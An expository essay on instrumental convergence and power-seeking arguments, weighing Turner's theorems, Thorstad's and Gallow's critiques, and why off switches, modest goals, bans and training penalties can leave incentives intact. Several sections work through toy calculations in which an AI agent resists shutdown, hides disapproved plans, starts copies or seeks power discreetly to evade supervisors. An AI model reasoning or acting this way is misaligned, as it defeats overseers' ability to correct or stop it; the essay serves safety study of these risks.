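The result of such a count depends on whether we rearrange the values of actions or of outcomes. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible actions and will die unless it climbs down the ladder. If we rearrange the values of the actions, four out of five settings favour another action, so most lead to death. If we rearrange the values of the outcomes instead, most settings favour staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli use this example to explain why retargetability over outcomes is the kind that should worry us. It also shows that we have to decide what the agent's goals are about before we can count them.

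Thorstad makes this point with a case he calls Dreamland. He replaces the off state with a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. The agent can move freely among them but can never leave. In the small world, nine of these states are enough to reverse the result. There are now 12 lasting states, and a Dreamland state comes first in 9 out of every 12 rankings. The count now favours going in by 3 to 1, when it used to favour staying out by the same ratio. Yet the rooms haven't changed, and an agent that goes in is still out of action for good.

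Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorems can respond in two ways, but that both have problems. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers could deal with the danger by building a Dreamland, so it was never much of a danger. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them about equally. This is more plausible, and Thorstad has some sympathy with it. But if nine similar states deserve no more weight than one, then the number of states was never a good guide to what agents want, and we can't conclude much from shutdown being only one state.

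The second response is right about ordinary goals. An agent that wants coffee delivered gets no coffee from any of the nine states, so it ranks them all equal with being off. Treating similar states as one would bring back the original 1 in 4, but an agent might also regard rooms A, B and C as much alike, which would make the count 1 against 1. The theorem doesn't determine which states to group together, because that depends on what the agent cares about, which is what we wanted the count to help us predict.

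### An agent does not act on rearranged values

Thorstad's other main objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the list of states. An agent that values being off at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut itself down. We can rearrange its values so that it would stay on, and there may be many more rearrangements that do this than ones that leave shutdown with the highest value. Their number doesn't change what the agent will do, because it acts on the values it has.

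The theorems could still be informative if the agent could easily have had one of the rearranged sets of values instead, but Thorstad doubts that it could. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, robbing her, blackmailing her and murdering her, which he values at 1, −100, −150 and −500. As in the small world, there are four outcomes and 24 ways to assign the values, and helping ranks highest in only 6 of them. Yet it would be absurd to say that he had a 3 in 4 chance of growing up a criminal. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the share of rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more dangerous. He did not acquire his values at random, and Thorstad expects that an advanced AI won't either, even if its training is imperfect.

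Thorstad's earlier and longer paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), raises a related problem that it calls designer neutrality. The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build an AI, so at most they show that those people need to exercise some judgement. Turner and colleagues concede part of this. They write that an arbitrary reward function should be expected to favour power under their conditions, but that designers usually try to specify a good one, though it may be hard to find one that avoids the problem. Thorstad objects that the whole argument for danger depends on this difficulty, which the theorems do not address.

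Krakovna and Kramar's result is a partial answer, because it rearranges only the values that training left open. But it treats the value of every unseen state as a separate, free choice, whereas people generalise. Someone who has never met this particular old lady still won't rob her, because what they have learned about other people applies to her too. The agent in CoinRun also generalised, by applying one simple, wrong rule to unfamiliar levels instead of giving them random values. That example supports the worry that training can produce an unintended goal, but not the idea that training picks goals at random from a list.

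### A reward function is not a goal

Alexander Turner, who led the work on the original theorems, at first drew strong conclusions from them. In a doctoral dissertation, Turner (2022) wrote that since most agents' goals conflict with ours, an agent "would very probably resist correction". Later that year, Turner came to think that the theorems can lead readers into the serious mistake of treating the reward function used in training as the trained system's goal.

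Suppose developers give the coffee robot a point for every cup it delivers. When the robot earns a point, the training algorithm adjusts its internal settings so that whatever it just did becomes more likely. After many such adjustments, the robot may care about coffee or about being near the kitchen, or it may have habits that no simple goal describes. It need not care about points, just as a pupil praised for reading may come to love reading rather than crave praise. Turner and Tadepalli say in a footnote that reward changes how a network generalises but does not ensure that it will pursue reward in new situations.

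This criticism concerns one way of applying the proofs, not the proofs themselves. In the model, most reward functions have an optimal policy that avoids shutdown. It is a mistake to conclude from this that training with most reward functions produces an agent that avoids shutdown. Turner still likes the mathematics, but has since judged that the original paper makes this mistake badly and that the paper with Tadepalli makes it less badly, because the later results also cover learned policies and do not require optimal ones.

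We can avoid the mistake by letting R stand for whatever goal the agent ends up with, as Krakovna and Kramar do. The theorem is then about goals again, but we need another way to find out which goals training produces.

### What survives

Turner and colleagues wrote partly in response to a suspicion that people who worry about power-seeking machines are only projecting human instincts onto them. Their model succeeds on this point. Its agents did not evolve, do not fear death and place no value on being switched on, yet many of them avoid shutdown because they can reach the outcomes they want only by staying on.

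Dreamland also doesn't affect arguments that don't count goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares published such an argument several years before Turner's theorems reached their final form. In their model, described earlier, an agent gathers resources from a region it doesn't care about and uses them in regions it does care about. They also prove a version for an agent that cares a little about the region it takes from. Suppose events in that region could change the agent's score by at most 5, while its resources would let the agent gain 8 elsewhere. Then every optimal plan takes something from the region. This holds however many states the region is divided into, because the proof compares two numbers for a single agent and doesn't count possible agents.

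They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or spoiled. The agent can spoil a bit to gain a unit of energy or use a unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible, with some regions counting for more than others. If one region counts for nothing and there are enough 0s to flip elsewhere, the agent spoils all or all but one of the bits in that region. If the region does count, the agent still changes it by turning bits into 1s or spoiling them for energy, leaving at most one 0.

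Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't rely on counting, but they have to assume that the agent maximises a score, can find the best plan, and doesn't care much about the region in question. Their model also places the agent outside the world it acts on, so it can represent the agent's own destruction only awkwardly. It supports the case for gathering resources better than the case for avoiding shutdown. For shutdown, it is more useful to compare what the agent expects to lose by being off with what it would give up to prevent that, as in the coffee robot example. Tarsney also compares sets of options directly, though he too finds limits on how much this lets us predict.

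The best reply to Thorstad is to treat the count as a measure of how much training has to achieve, rather than as a forecast. If only a small share of the goals that fit an agent's training would lead it to accept shutdown in a new situation, then the training has to favour that share. Good behaviour in the situations already tested doesn't guarantee this, since all of the goals that fit would have produced the same behaviour there. Developers who say their system will accept shutdown would have to explain how their training favoured those goals over the others.

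Thorstad can answer that a decent upbringing does this routinely, and that it rules out robbery, blackmail and murder together instead of one at a time. He also points out that the well-known cases of agents learning the wrong goal mostly involve very simple systems, and he expects the problem to shrink as systems learn from a wider range of situations. Whether he is right depends on what a system that accepts shutdown in every test has learned. It may have learned to let people switch it off, or something else that produced the same behaviour in the tests, just as running to the end of the level looked the same as fetching the coin.

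## How strong a conclusion the reasoning supports

To warn that advanced AI could take control of the world, it is not enough to show that control would be useful to it. Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

- The usefulness claim: certain means, such as money or power, would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals.
- The pursuit claim: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those means.
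- The takeover claim: they would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad calls these three claims Goal Realization, Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. In the standard wording, Bostrom says that certain subgoals are useful and infers that agents are likely to pursue them. Several later definitions mention only usefulness, so a writer can defend the easiest of the three claims and then rely on a harder one.

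### Why each claim needs its own argument

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. He also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and he won't give those up for a large gain. So the usefulness claim is true of him and money, but anyone who predicted a robbery from it would be wrong.

He does pursue money in the ordinary way, since he hopes to be paid every month. So the pursuit claim is true of him too, but it doesn't follow that he would go to extremes. Few people rob banks, and very few try to rule the world. Thorstad attributes this partly to the poor odds and partly to most people finding the prospect unappealing.

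In a draft posted on LessWrong, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives other reasons why an agent might not pursue something useful. Being a billionaire would probably help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail anyway. An agent with no scruples could pass up something useful for the same reasons. Gallow therefore distrusts the phrase "the AI will be incentivised to gain power". It can mean that power would be valuable to the AI if it had some, or that seeking power would be rational given the costs, the risks and the alternatives. The first claim is easier to show, but we need the second to predict what the AI will do.

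A common reply is that acquiring power would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks are minor is already assuming something about its desires. This answer doesn't work for some drawbacks, because a more capable agent is less likely to fail and needs less time, whatever it wants. But greater ability doesn't reduce a drawback like the harm to the bank's customers, which counts only if the agent minds it.

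Whether power is always useful depends on what "power" means. If it means the ability to pursue your ends without any drawbacks, then power is useful by definition, but that doesn't show that superintelligent machines would seek it. Birthday candles without any drawbacks would also be useful, and nobody expects such machines to stockpile them. If power means having more options, the claim is more informative but sometimes false, since more options take longer to consider and having more than your neighbours may make them resent you. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's version also needs to explain what promoting a goal means, for example whether it means making the goal more probable.

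The takeover claim also raises the question of how far an agent would go to protect its goal. Suppose the coffee robot values the coffee at 1 and faces a 20 percent chance of shutdown. It can hire guards for its off switch, each of whom costs 0.02 and halves the remaining chance. The first guard is worth 0.10, the second 0.05, the third 0.025 and the fourth 0.0125, so the robot hires three. If the coffee were worth 1,000, it would hire thirteen, only ten more for a goal a thousand times as valuable.

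A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible has no such stopping point, because the billionth tonne of steel makes as many paperclips as the first. An argument for takeover therefore needs a premise about the agent's goal, such as that each additional resource is always worth about as much to it as the last. It also needs a premise about the agent's other values, to explain why concern for people doesn't hold the agent back as it holds Thorstad back from the bank.

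### The argument from misalignment

A common argument for the takeover claim starts from misalignment, the mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what people intend. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a leading version, which Thorstad sets out as six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
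3. Building aligned ones will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned ones will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad reduces the part about motives to two premises: people will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned agents, and such agents would probably pursue some things far enough to disempower humanity. If both are true, so is the takeover claim.

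His main complaint is that "misaligned" has to mean the same thing in both premises. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, for example, call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. By that standard, a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned. Developers may well deploy many systems with flaws like this, but such flaws would be unlikely to end human control.

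The second premise needs something much worse, and Thorstad describes two possibilities. Suppose an agent ought to count the loss of human control as −1,000,000. In "catastrophic underweighting", it counts the loss as only −10, say, and accepts it for a gain of 11. In "rapid swamping", it may count the loss in full, but it can get enough of something else it values to outweigh the loss. An agent that gained 1 from every extra cup of green tea would accept the loss if taking control let it produce two million cups. Slightly overvaluing tea can therefore be enough, provided that the value of another cup never falls and the agent can make enough of them.

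Defenders of the argument give three reasons to expect serious misalignment. First, designers may reward the wrong thing, as when an agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Stuart Russell imagines a system told to cure cancer as fast as possible, which gives everyone tumours to speed up its trials. Second, training may produce a goal that works only in the training environment. One agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when it reached places with plenty of keys. Third, developers may not notice a bad goal, because a system's goals are hard to read from its internal workings and the system may have a reason to hide them.

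Thorstad accepts that all of this happens to some degree, but doubts it will become bad enough to support the takeover claim. Russell's cancer machine goes wrong because its designers gave it one crude instruction, and Thorstad sees no reason to think a superintelligence would have to receive its goals that way. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He regards mistakes like the one with the keys as mostly a problem of simple systems, and adds that no known case of a goal generalising badly comes close to what the takeover claim requires.

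Yudkowsky's answer to this kind of evidence is that a system can understand a value without holding it. When a system has false beliefs, its predictions fail, and correcting them in training usually improves its other predictions too. Nothing similar corrects a goal that produces good behaviour in every training situation but bad behaviour elsewhere. Ngo and Bales add that if a misaligned system had a reason to deceive us about its goals, we would expect it to give the same reassuring answer about tumours.

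Carlsmith's version also requires less than Thorstad's summary suggests. Thorstad's takeover claim is about a wide range of intelligent agents, whereas Carlsmith needs only some misaligned systems to seek power in high-impact ways, and one sufficiently capable system might be enough. Carlsmith, whom Tarsney quotes, thinks power is useful "almost by definition", so an agent with a problematic objective will generally have a reason to gain it, other things equal. But other things were not equal in the bank example, and Carlsmith still has to show that a system people have trained and chosen to deploy would lack Thorstad's scruples.

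MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, takes a stronger position. *The Problem* (2024) argues that a superintelligence is very likely to have the wrong goals, and that if researchers build one with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. One of its premises is that AI will not stop at human ability. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without any record of human games, went from knowing nothing to surpassing every human player in three days. The premise matters for comparisons with people, since one person's bad values do limited damage partly because other people can resist.

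These replies show that Thorstad's evidence is weak, but they don't establish the takeover claim. If we can't infer a model's goals from its good answers, we remain uncertain about those goals, and that uncertainty isn't evidence that they are terrible. Tarsney notes that even a 50 percent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Our inability to rule takeover out can therefore support a case for precautions, but MIRI's prediction of extinction needs evidence that goals bad enough for takeover are likely.

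### What we can predict about an agent with random desires

Gallow concedes a lot to defenders of the thesis. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, that always chooses the option with the highest expected value and has random desires. Random here means that we have no reason to expect Sia to prefer one outcome to another, and that learning how much it likes one outcome reveals nothing about how much it likes the rest. An outcome is a complete history of the world, including Sia's own choices, so Sia can have preferences about what it does. If it wants to calculate the digits of pi, for instance, it may dislike stopping to turn people into raw materials.

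In a single choice between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, so we can't predict the choice from these assumptions. With three or more options, and if the random desires follow a bell curve, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose an option that leaves less to chance. An option with a certain result is as good as that result, which might be superb or dreadful, while an option that could lead to any of a hundred results usually has a middling value because the good and bad ones partly cancel out. The more certain option is therefore more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration with three options, Sia's chances of choosing each are about 38, 33 and 29 percent.

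Sia also tends to choose options that leave it more choices later. Suppose there is a different prize on each of ten days and Sia can take only one. It takes the first day's prize only if it prefers that prize to the other nine, so nine times out of ten it waits. For a similar reason, Sia tends to keep its present desires. Suppose it can keep them and choose between A and B, or change them in a way that guarantees it will choose B. The three possible histories are A with the old desires, B with the old desires, and B with new ones. If each is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, it keeps its desires two times out of three.

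Gallow finds no such general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence. If anything, an agent that makes itself more intelligent leaves more to chance, because it can't foresee what it will choose afterwards. A preference for having more choices can also lead an agent to take risks. Sia might, for example, have to choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. More of its possible plans begin with roulette, so, other things being equal, Sia will probably play if it picks a plan at the start and sticks to it.

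An outcome can also be very unlikely even when there is a bias towards it. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either. Gallow concludes that the thesis contains "grains of truth", but that these do not, on their own, support Bostrom's suggestion that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

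A reader commenting on the draft objected that Gallow compares complete plans, when the question is whether most winning plans start the same way, for example by improving technology. That could be true even if any two complete plans were equally likely to win. Gallow replied that two of the biases he describes conflict here. Plans that start by gaining abilities are favoured because they are more numerous, but they are also less predictable, which counts against them, and he did not know which effect would be larger.

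Suppose Sia has ten moves, each a metre east or west. It can instead spend the first move picking up a bicycle and then make nine moves of ten metres each. There are 1,024 possible histories without the bicycle and 512 with it. If Sia values each history independently and at random, it therefore leaves the bicycle behind two times out of three. But if it wants to get as far east as possible, the bicycle takes it 90 metres instead of 10.

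The disagreement is therefore mostly about the assumption that Sia's feelings about one history are unrelated to its feelings about another. Several readers rightly objected to this assumption. Somebody who wants to be 80 metres east usually prefers 70 metres to 10. Tools, money and energy are useful because agents care about features that many outcomes share, and the usual convergent subgoals don't appear in a model that removes those features. Gallow's result still matters because it shows that we can't derive these subgoals from rationality and complete ignorance about goals, so we have to assume something about what goals are like. One reader went further and argued that the only non-arbitrary way to say which goals are likely is to look at which ones training produces.

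### When nobody can say which position has more power

Tarsney also studies agents with random goals, but he is more sympathetic to the thesis. He distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Given two positions, such an agent might be at least as likely to choose the more powerful one, more likely to choose it, or practically certain to choose it. The clearest cases are the ones described earlier, where one position offers everything the other does and more.

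Most real choices aren't like that, so Tarsney asks whether we could rank every position on a single scale of power and use it to predict what an agent with random goals would probably choose. He proves that we can't without knowing more about which goals are likely. His proof works for any choice with three or more outcomes. Suppose there are ten. Position A lets an agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Position B lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table gives the expected value of each position to two agents that score an outcome 1 if it satisfies them and 0 if it doesn't.

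| Agent | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with every outcome except one | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Satisfied with only one outcome | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the power to prevent a disaster, while an agent that is hard to please wants the power to bring about the one thing it likes. When one position offers the first kind of power and another offers the second, neither is simply more powerful, so we can't use the thesis to predict which one an agent will choose unless we know how easy it is to please.

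The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an agent that maximises expected value, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Such an agent might accept large risks to get it. Suppose carrying on as it is has an expected value of 0.3, taking control has a value of 1, and a failed attempt has a value of 0. The agent should then try whenever its chance of success is above 30 percent, but if carrying on were worth 0.95, it should try only if the chance were above 95 percent. Tarsney therefore thinks that the thesis is more informative about an AI with a real chance of near-absolute power than about one among many rivals, where seeking power is risky and may require giving up other things the agent wants.

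One person can have absolute power over something without taking power from anyone else. Tarsney imagines a group ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they would all give way if anyone suggested something different. Each of them can get any pizza they like, so each has absolute power over the order. Gaining power takes it from others only when the parties want different things and won't give way. People and a misaligned AI probably meet those conditions, but that is an additional premise.

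Tarsney's agents might also dislike seeking power so much that they never do so, in which case no prediction about what agents will choose could be practically certain. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, we should think it no more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it, so the weaker predictions might still hold. If developers trained a system to be averse to power, we would have reason to think aversion more likely. He does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

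### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that rationality doesn't require it. The argument concerns means-rationality, the skill of choosing suitable means to whatever ends one has. An agent is irrational in this sense if it fails to take a required means to a goal it has. An agent that abandons a goal will later do nothing to achieve it, but by then it no longer has that goal. The paper concludes that the agent doesn't make a mistake at any point.

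Some philosophers think that rationality leaves people free to drop their ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* considers a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes this requires killing a rival. On the wide-scope view, the ruler can meet the requirements of rationality by intending to kill the rival, giving up the intention to stay in power, or revising the belief.

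When Rhyss presented the paper on a forum, several readers replied that the mistake comes earlier. One of them imagines Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. If she doesn't press it, she does nothing irrational on the second day, because she no longer cares about the wall. But when she decided not to press it, she still wanted a blue wall and knew she had to keep the goal to get one. The reader argues that means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to its goal, whether or not it will still care about that goal later.

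Rhyss answered that the usual rule doesn't apply when the means is the goal itself, because the failure always comes after the agent has given up the goal. Another reader suspected that the two sides meant different things by "goal". If having a goal means choosing whatever the agent expects to bring the result about, the agent will also reject a plan to drop the goal. But an agent may drop its goal if it can have one without caring in that way whether the result happens. The self-modifying agents that Everitt and colleagues studied divided in much the same way.

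The reply about Marian is convincing for an agent that cares about results beyond the present moment. But Rhyss is right that an agent can have a goal without caring about later results. Rhyss also makes two concessions that limit what follows for AI. Keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, so the usefulness claim survives. AI systems might also preserve their goals for other reasons, for example because developers built them to judge the future by their present values. We would then need evidence about those systems, rather than a rule that every rational agent must obey.

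### Most goals or most plans

Some researchers argue that extremely hard tasks are dangerous whoever attempts them, whatever their motives. If we picked a random plan from all those that would achieve something that hard, such as making a working computer copy of a human brain, they think carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

Alexander Turner, whose theorems the previous section described, replies that this is a claim about most plans, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals. He calls the claim about plans success-conditioned convergence. To get a prediction from either claim, we have to assume something about how an AI comes up with and chooses plans. Turner calls this the AI's psychology, meaning anything that affects how it works out its next action. A random draw from all successful plans, with shorter ones more likely, is itself such an assumption.

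Suppose the best plan for curing a disease has a 90 percent chance of success but endangers people, while the best safe plan has an 80 percent chance. Researchers call the ten-point loss from choosing the safe plan an alignment tax. The facts of medicine determine the size of that loss, but whether the AI accepts it depends on how the AI chooses. A system that only maximises its chance of success picks the dangerous plan, while a system that rules out dangerous plans picks the safe one. If no safe plan existed, anyone who succeeded would do harm. If a safe plan worked just as well, any harm would be due to the way the AI chose.

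One critic answered Turner with an example from physics. Two equal containers of gas are joined by an open sliding door, and you want to close it with more than 55 percent of the particles on one side. In principle, you could do this by moving the door extremely fast and letting particles through in only one direction. Even so, a good first explanation of why you will fail is that very few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. If very few successful plans are safe, that might be a good first explanation of why an AI's plan would turn out dangerous.

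The comparison with gas particles is fair but limited, because developers try to train AI systems to choose unusual plans and nobody trains gas particles. Anyone who uses the comparison has to show that this training will fail or that competition will reward systems trained without it. Turner does not argue that advanced AI is safe, and he allows for a weaker conjecture that developers who train hard for success alone will by default get systems that choose dangerous plans, largely because there are so many such plans.

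Predicting what an AI will do therefore requires assumptions about both what it wants and how it chooses. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* similarly argues that the strength of the usefulness and pursuit claims depends on which goals superintelligent agents are likely to have and how rational they are. Much of the formal work assumes that agents maximise expected value.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, objects that no real system could satisfy that assumption, because realistic decisions involve too many interacting variables for any physically possible computer to calculate a complete utility function. He concludes that this rules out the convergence of instrumental values. He also argues that language models get their goals from users' prompts and have no drive of their own to survive.

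This is a good objection to treating real systems as perfect maximisers, but it doesn't rule out convergence. The coffee robot compared two or three options, and it didn't need a complete theory of value to see that it couldn't deliver coffee while switched off. It didn't need a drive to survive either, and it would have had the same reason to keep running if its goal had come from a prompt. A system that calculates badly may overlook such reasons or weigh them wrongly, which makes the system harder to predict but doesn't make it safe.

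### Models that do not have one narrow goal

In a 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, criticises predictions that misaligned power-seeking will inevitably destroy humanity. He finds the reasoning vague and objects that it rests on an unstated assumption that AI models pursue a single, coherent, narrow goal and choose every action as a means to it. He thinks this assumption conflicts with what researchers observe. Anthropic's work on introspection and on the personas that models adopt has found that models are far more psychologically complex than this. Amodei still regards power-seeking as a real risk, but he prefers an argument for it that he considers more moderate and robust.

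His objection doesn't affect the usefulness claim, since more computing power would help a programming agent whether it had one goal or fifty. It applies to the claims about pursuit and takeover, because an agent with many values or habits is more like Thorstad outside the bank than like a paperclip maximiser. Someone defending Amodei gave the example of an agent trained to write code. It might understand that taking over the world would raise the chance that its program gets finished, but its training has shaped it to write code, not to maximise that chance. People can also find an argument sound without being moved to act on it.

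Critics reply that Amodei is describing current and near-future models, which aren't yet powerful enough for the argument to apply. They regard the pursuit of useful means as a general fact about competition, seen in economics, biology and computer security. They add that an AI without any tendency to seek power won't be capable enough for what people ultimately want from it. Even if somebody does build a capable enough AI that doesn't seek power, they argue, somebody else can build a stronger one that does, probably with less effort.

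The critics are right that a description of today's models can't settle how later ones will behave, especially if developers train them for longer tasks in which planning matters more. But the claim that very capable systems must seek power needs separate support. Claude's part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed in November 2026, is some evidence that a system can do extremely hard intellectual work without seeking power, although Claude had a human partner and did not have to compete for resources. The argument about a stronger rival is better, but it relies partly on assumptions about people, namely that some developers will build power-seeking systems because those systems win, and that nobody will stop them.

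Having many goals doesn't guarantee safety either. In the green tea example, the agent gave full weight to the loss of human control and still accepted it, because the gains from one of its other values kept growing. For a model's many goals to reassure us, we would need to know that its concern for people still carries enough weight when the possible gains become very large.

### A checklist for placing an argument

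Take the argument "Almost any AI system would do better with more computing power, so advanced AI will seize the world's data centres." These questions help to show how far it gets:

1. Which of the three claims does the evidence support? Here it supports usefulness, while the conclusion is about pursuit and possibly takeover.
2. What does "almost any" count? It could refer to possible goals, to possible plans or to the systems that developers are likely to build. Only the last tells us directly what to expect.
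3. What would the action cost, and what else could the system do? Renting computers may be cheaper than seizing them.
4. What else does the system value, and how heavily? One that cares about the owners may leave their data centres alone, as Thorstad leaves the bank alone.
5. When would it have enough? A system with a short task may need one more machine, while a system that wants as many digits of pi as possible could always use another.
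6. How does it choose? The argument is stronger if the system plans far ahead and picks whatever works best, and weaker if it mostly follows trained habits.
7. Is the conclusion that seizure is likely, or only that it is more likely than some alternative?

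## Why simple fixes often leave the incentive in place

People new to instrumental convergence usually propose one of four remedies: switch the system off if it misbehaves, give it a modest goal, forbid the bad behaviour, or penalise it in training. All four help in some circumstances. We can identify these circumstances by applying the comparison derived earlier, in which an agent has a reason to prevent its shutdown if the chance of shutdown, multiplied by the value at stake, is greater than the value the agent would give up to prevent it. A remedy leaves the incentive as it was if it changes neither these quantities nor how the agent compares them.

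### Switching it off when it misbehaves

The threat of shutdown makes misbehaviour riskier for an agent, but it can also give the agent a reason to hide what it is doing. Suppose an agent can follow a plan its owners approve of, which it values at 6, or a plan they would object to, which it values at 10. If there is an even chance that they will notice the second plan and switch the agent off before it achieves anything, that plan is worth only 5, and the agent follows the approved one. Now suppose the agent can hide the second plan, which cuts the chance of discovery to 10 percent. The plan is then worth 9, or 8 after subtracting 1 for the effort of hiding, so the agent chooses it over the approved one despite the threat.

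Making the threat more severe doesn't solve this. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines somebody with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. The AI can still defect if it first takes control of the explosives, the detonator or the person.

An off switch is still worth having. It works on a system that can't reach it, can't hide and can't influence the people in charge, as long as those people recognise misbehaviour in time. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that it is easy to program a simple agent to shut down when a button is pressed. The difficulty starts with agents capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, manipulating their programmers or building other agents that have no button.

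### Giving it a modest goal

A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible can always use more steel, so an obvious improvement is to ask for a fixed number. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it still can't be certain that it has succeeded, because it may have miscounted or some may be defective. So it counts them again, inspects each one and builds more computers to look for mistakes it may have missed.

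Suppose success is worth 1 to this agent and it is 99 percent sure of success after the first count. If every recount removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, the first recount adds 0.009 to the expected value, the second adds 0.0009, and so on. The gains are tiny, but the agent cares about nothing else, so it has no reason to stop. If each recount also subtracted even 0.001, the agent would recount once and then stop.

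A modest goal therefore does reduce the incentive. By the end, a shutdown would barely lower the paperclip agent's chance of success, so a small competing concern would be enough to make it accept one. But its goal doesn't include a competing concern. Telling it to stop at 95 percent confidence only sets a minimum, so it could still choose an extravagant plan that gives 99.999 percent.

A deadline helps in a different way. If only paperclips made before five o'clock count, the agent has no use for the factory after that. But it still has a reason to prevent a shutdown at noon, and a very capable agent might do a lot of damage before the deadline.

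Some people would rather give the agent a kind goal than a small one. *The Veto Variable* argues that a goal of human welfare would stop the agent from killing everyone, but not from interfering with the few people who can override it. Suppose the goal adds up the welfare of eight billion people, and ten of them hold the override. Even if the agent reduced those ten people's welfare to zero, the total would fall by only about one part in a billion, so a slightly better chance of finishing its work could outweigh the loss. The argument applies to an agent that regards its goal as settled and sees no value in people correcting it.

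### Forbidding the bad behaviour

Banning one plan doesn't remove the agent's reason for wanting it. Suppose blocking the off switch is worth 95 to an agent, persuading the operator to wait is worth 93, starting a copy elsewhere is worth 90, and leaving people free to switch it off is worth 80. If its designers forbid blocking the switch, it persuades the operator. If they forbid that too, it starts a copy. It leaves people free to switch it off only after the designers also forbid copying, and only if they haven't missed another plan worth more than 80.

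LessWrong's entry calls this the nearest unblocked strategy problem, because once one plan is forbidden, the agent often switches to the most similar plan that is still allowed. For example, an agent that has to keep its off switch may build a successor without one. The problem gets worse as agents become more capable, because they have more plans to choose from.

A general rule leaves fewer gaps than a list of bans, but a small error in it can matter a lot. Ngo and colleagues imagine a system that has learned to value both honesty and making as much money as possible. If its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours and it can think of many ways to make money, some of them will probably be honest by its standards but dishonest by ours, and the system will tend to find those as it looks for profit.

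Soares and colleagues object to this approach. They say that if a toaster burns the bread, we shouldn't add a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. An agent that wants to deceive people and is penalized for deception has a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the penalty doesn't cover. They think we shouldn't build an agent that runs this search, even if we expect the search to fail.

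Bans work well when the designers control every available action. A chess program can't move a rook diagonally because the software rejects the move. Bans also work when the agent gives weight to what people ask. Thorstad compares this to a dog that drops food when told to, because it cares about the request even though it still wants to eat. For an agent like that, a clear instruction may be enough. In some tests of language models, clearer instructions have sharply reduced resistance to shutdown.

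### Penalising it in training

Training can in principle remove the incentive by changing what a system values or does by habit, but a penalty applies only to what supervisors notice. Suppose seeking extra power earns a system 2 points because it leads to better results, and supervisors deduct 10 points when they notice it. If they notice 90 percent of open attempts and 10 percent of discreet ones, open power-seeking scores −7 on average, discreet power-seeking scores 1 and refraining scores 0. Training then favours discreet power-seeking, even if the system never set out to deceive anyone. Refraining would score highest if supervisors noticed more than 20 percent of discreet attempts.

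Ngo and colleagues warn that penalising power-seeking could inadvertently reward power-seeking that people don't notice. They describe some simple precedents. In one experiment, people gave feedback to a system that was learning to grasp a ball with a claw. It learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping. In another, digital organisms evolved to recognise when they were being evaluated and stopped their unwanted behaviour until the evaluation ended.

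Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, thinks that training an agent to be reliably averse to resisting shutdown might fail for the usual reasons to expect misalignment: developers might reward the wrong behaviour, the agent might learn the wrong lesson, and its goals are hard to check. Training might also fail because the agent begins working against its developers partway through. What counts as resistance also depends on human preferences. For example, avoiding an early shutdown by manipulating the user is resistance, but avoiding it by pleasing the user isn't.

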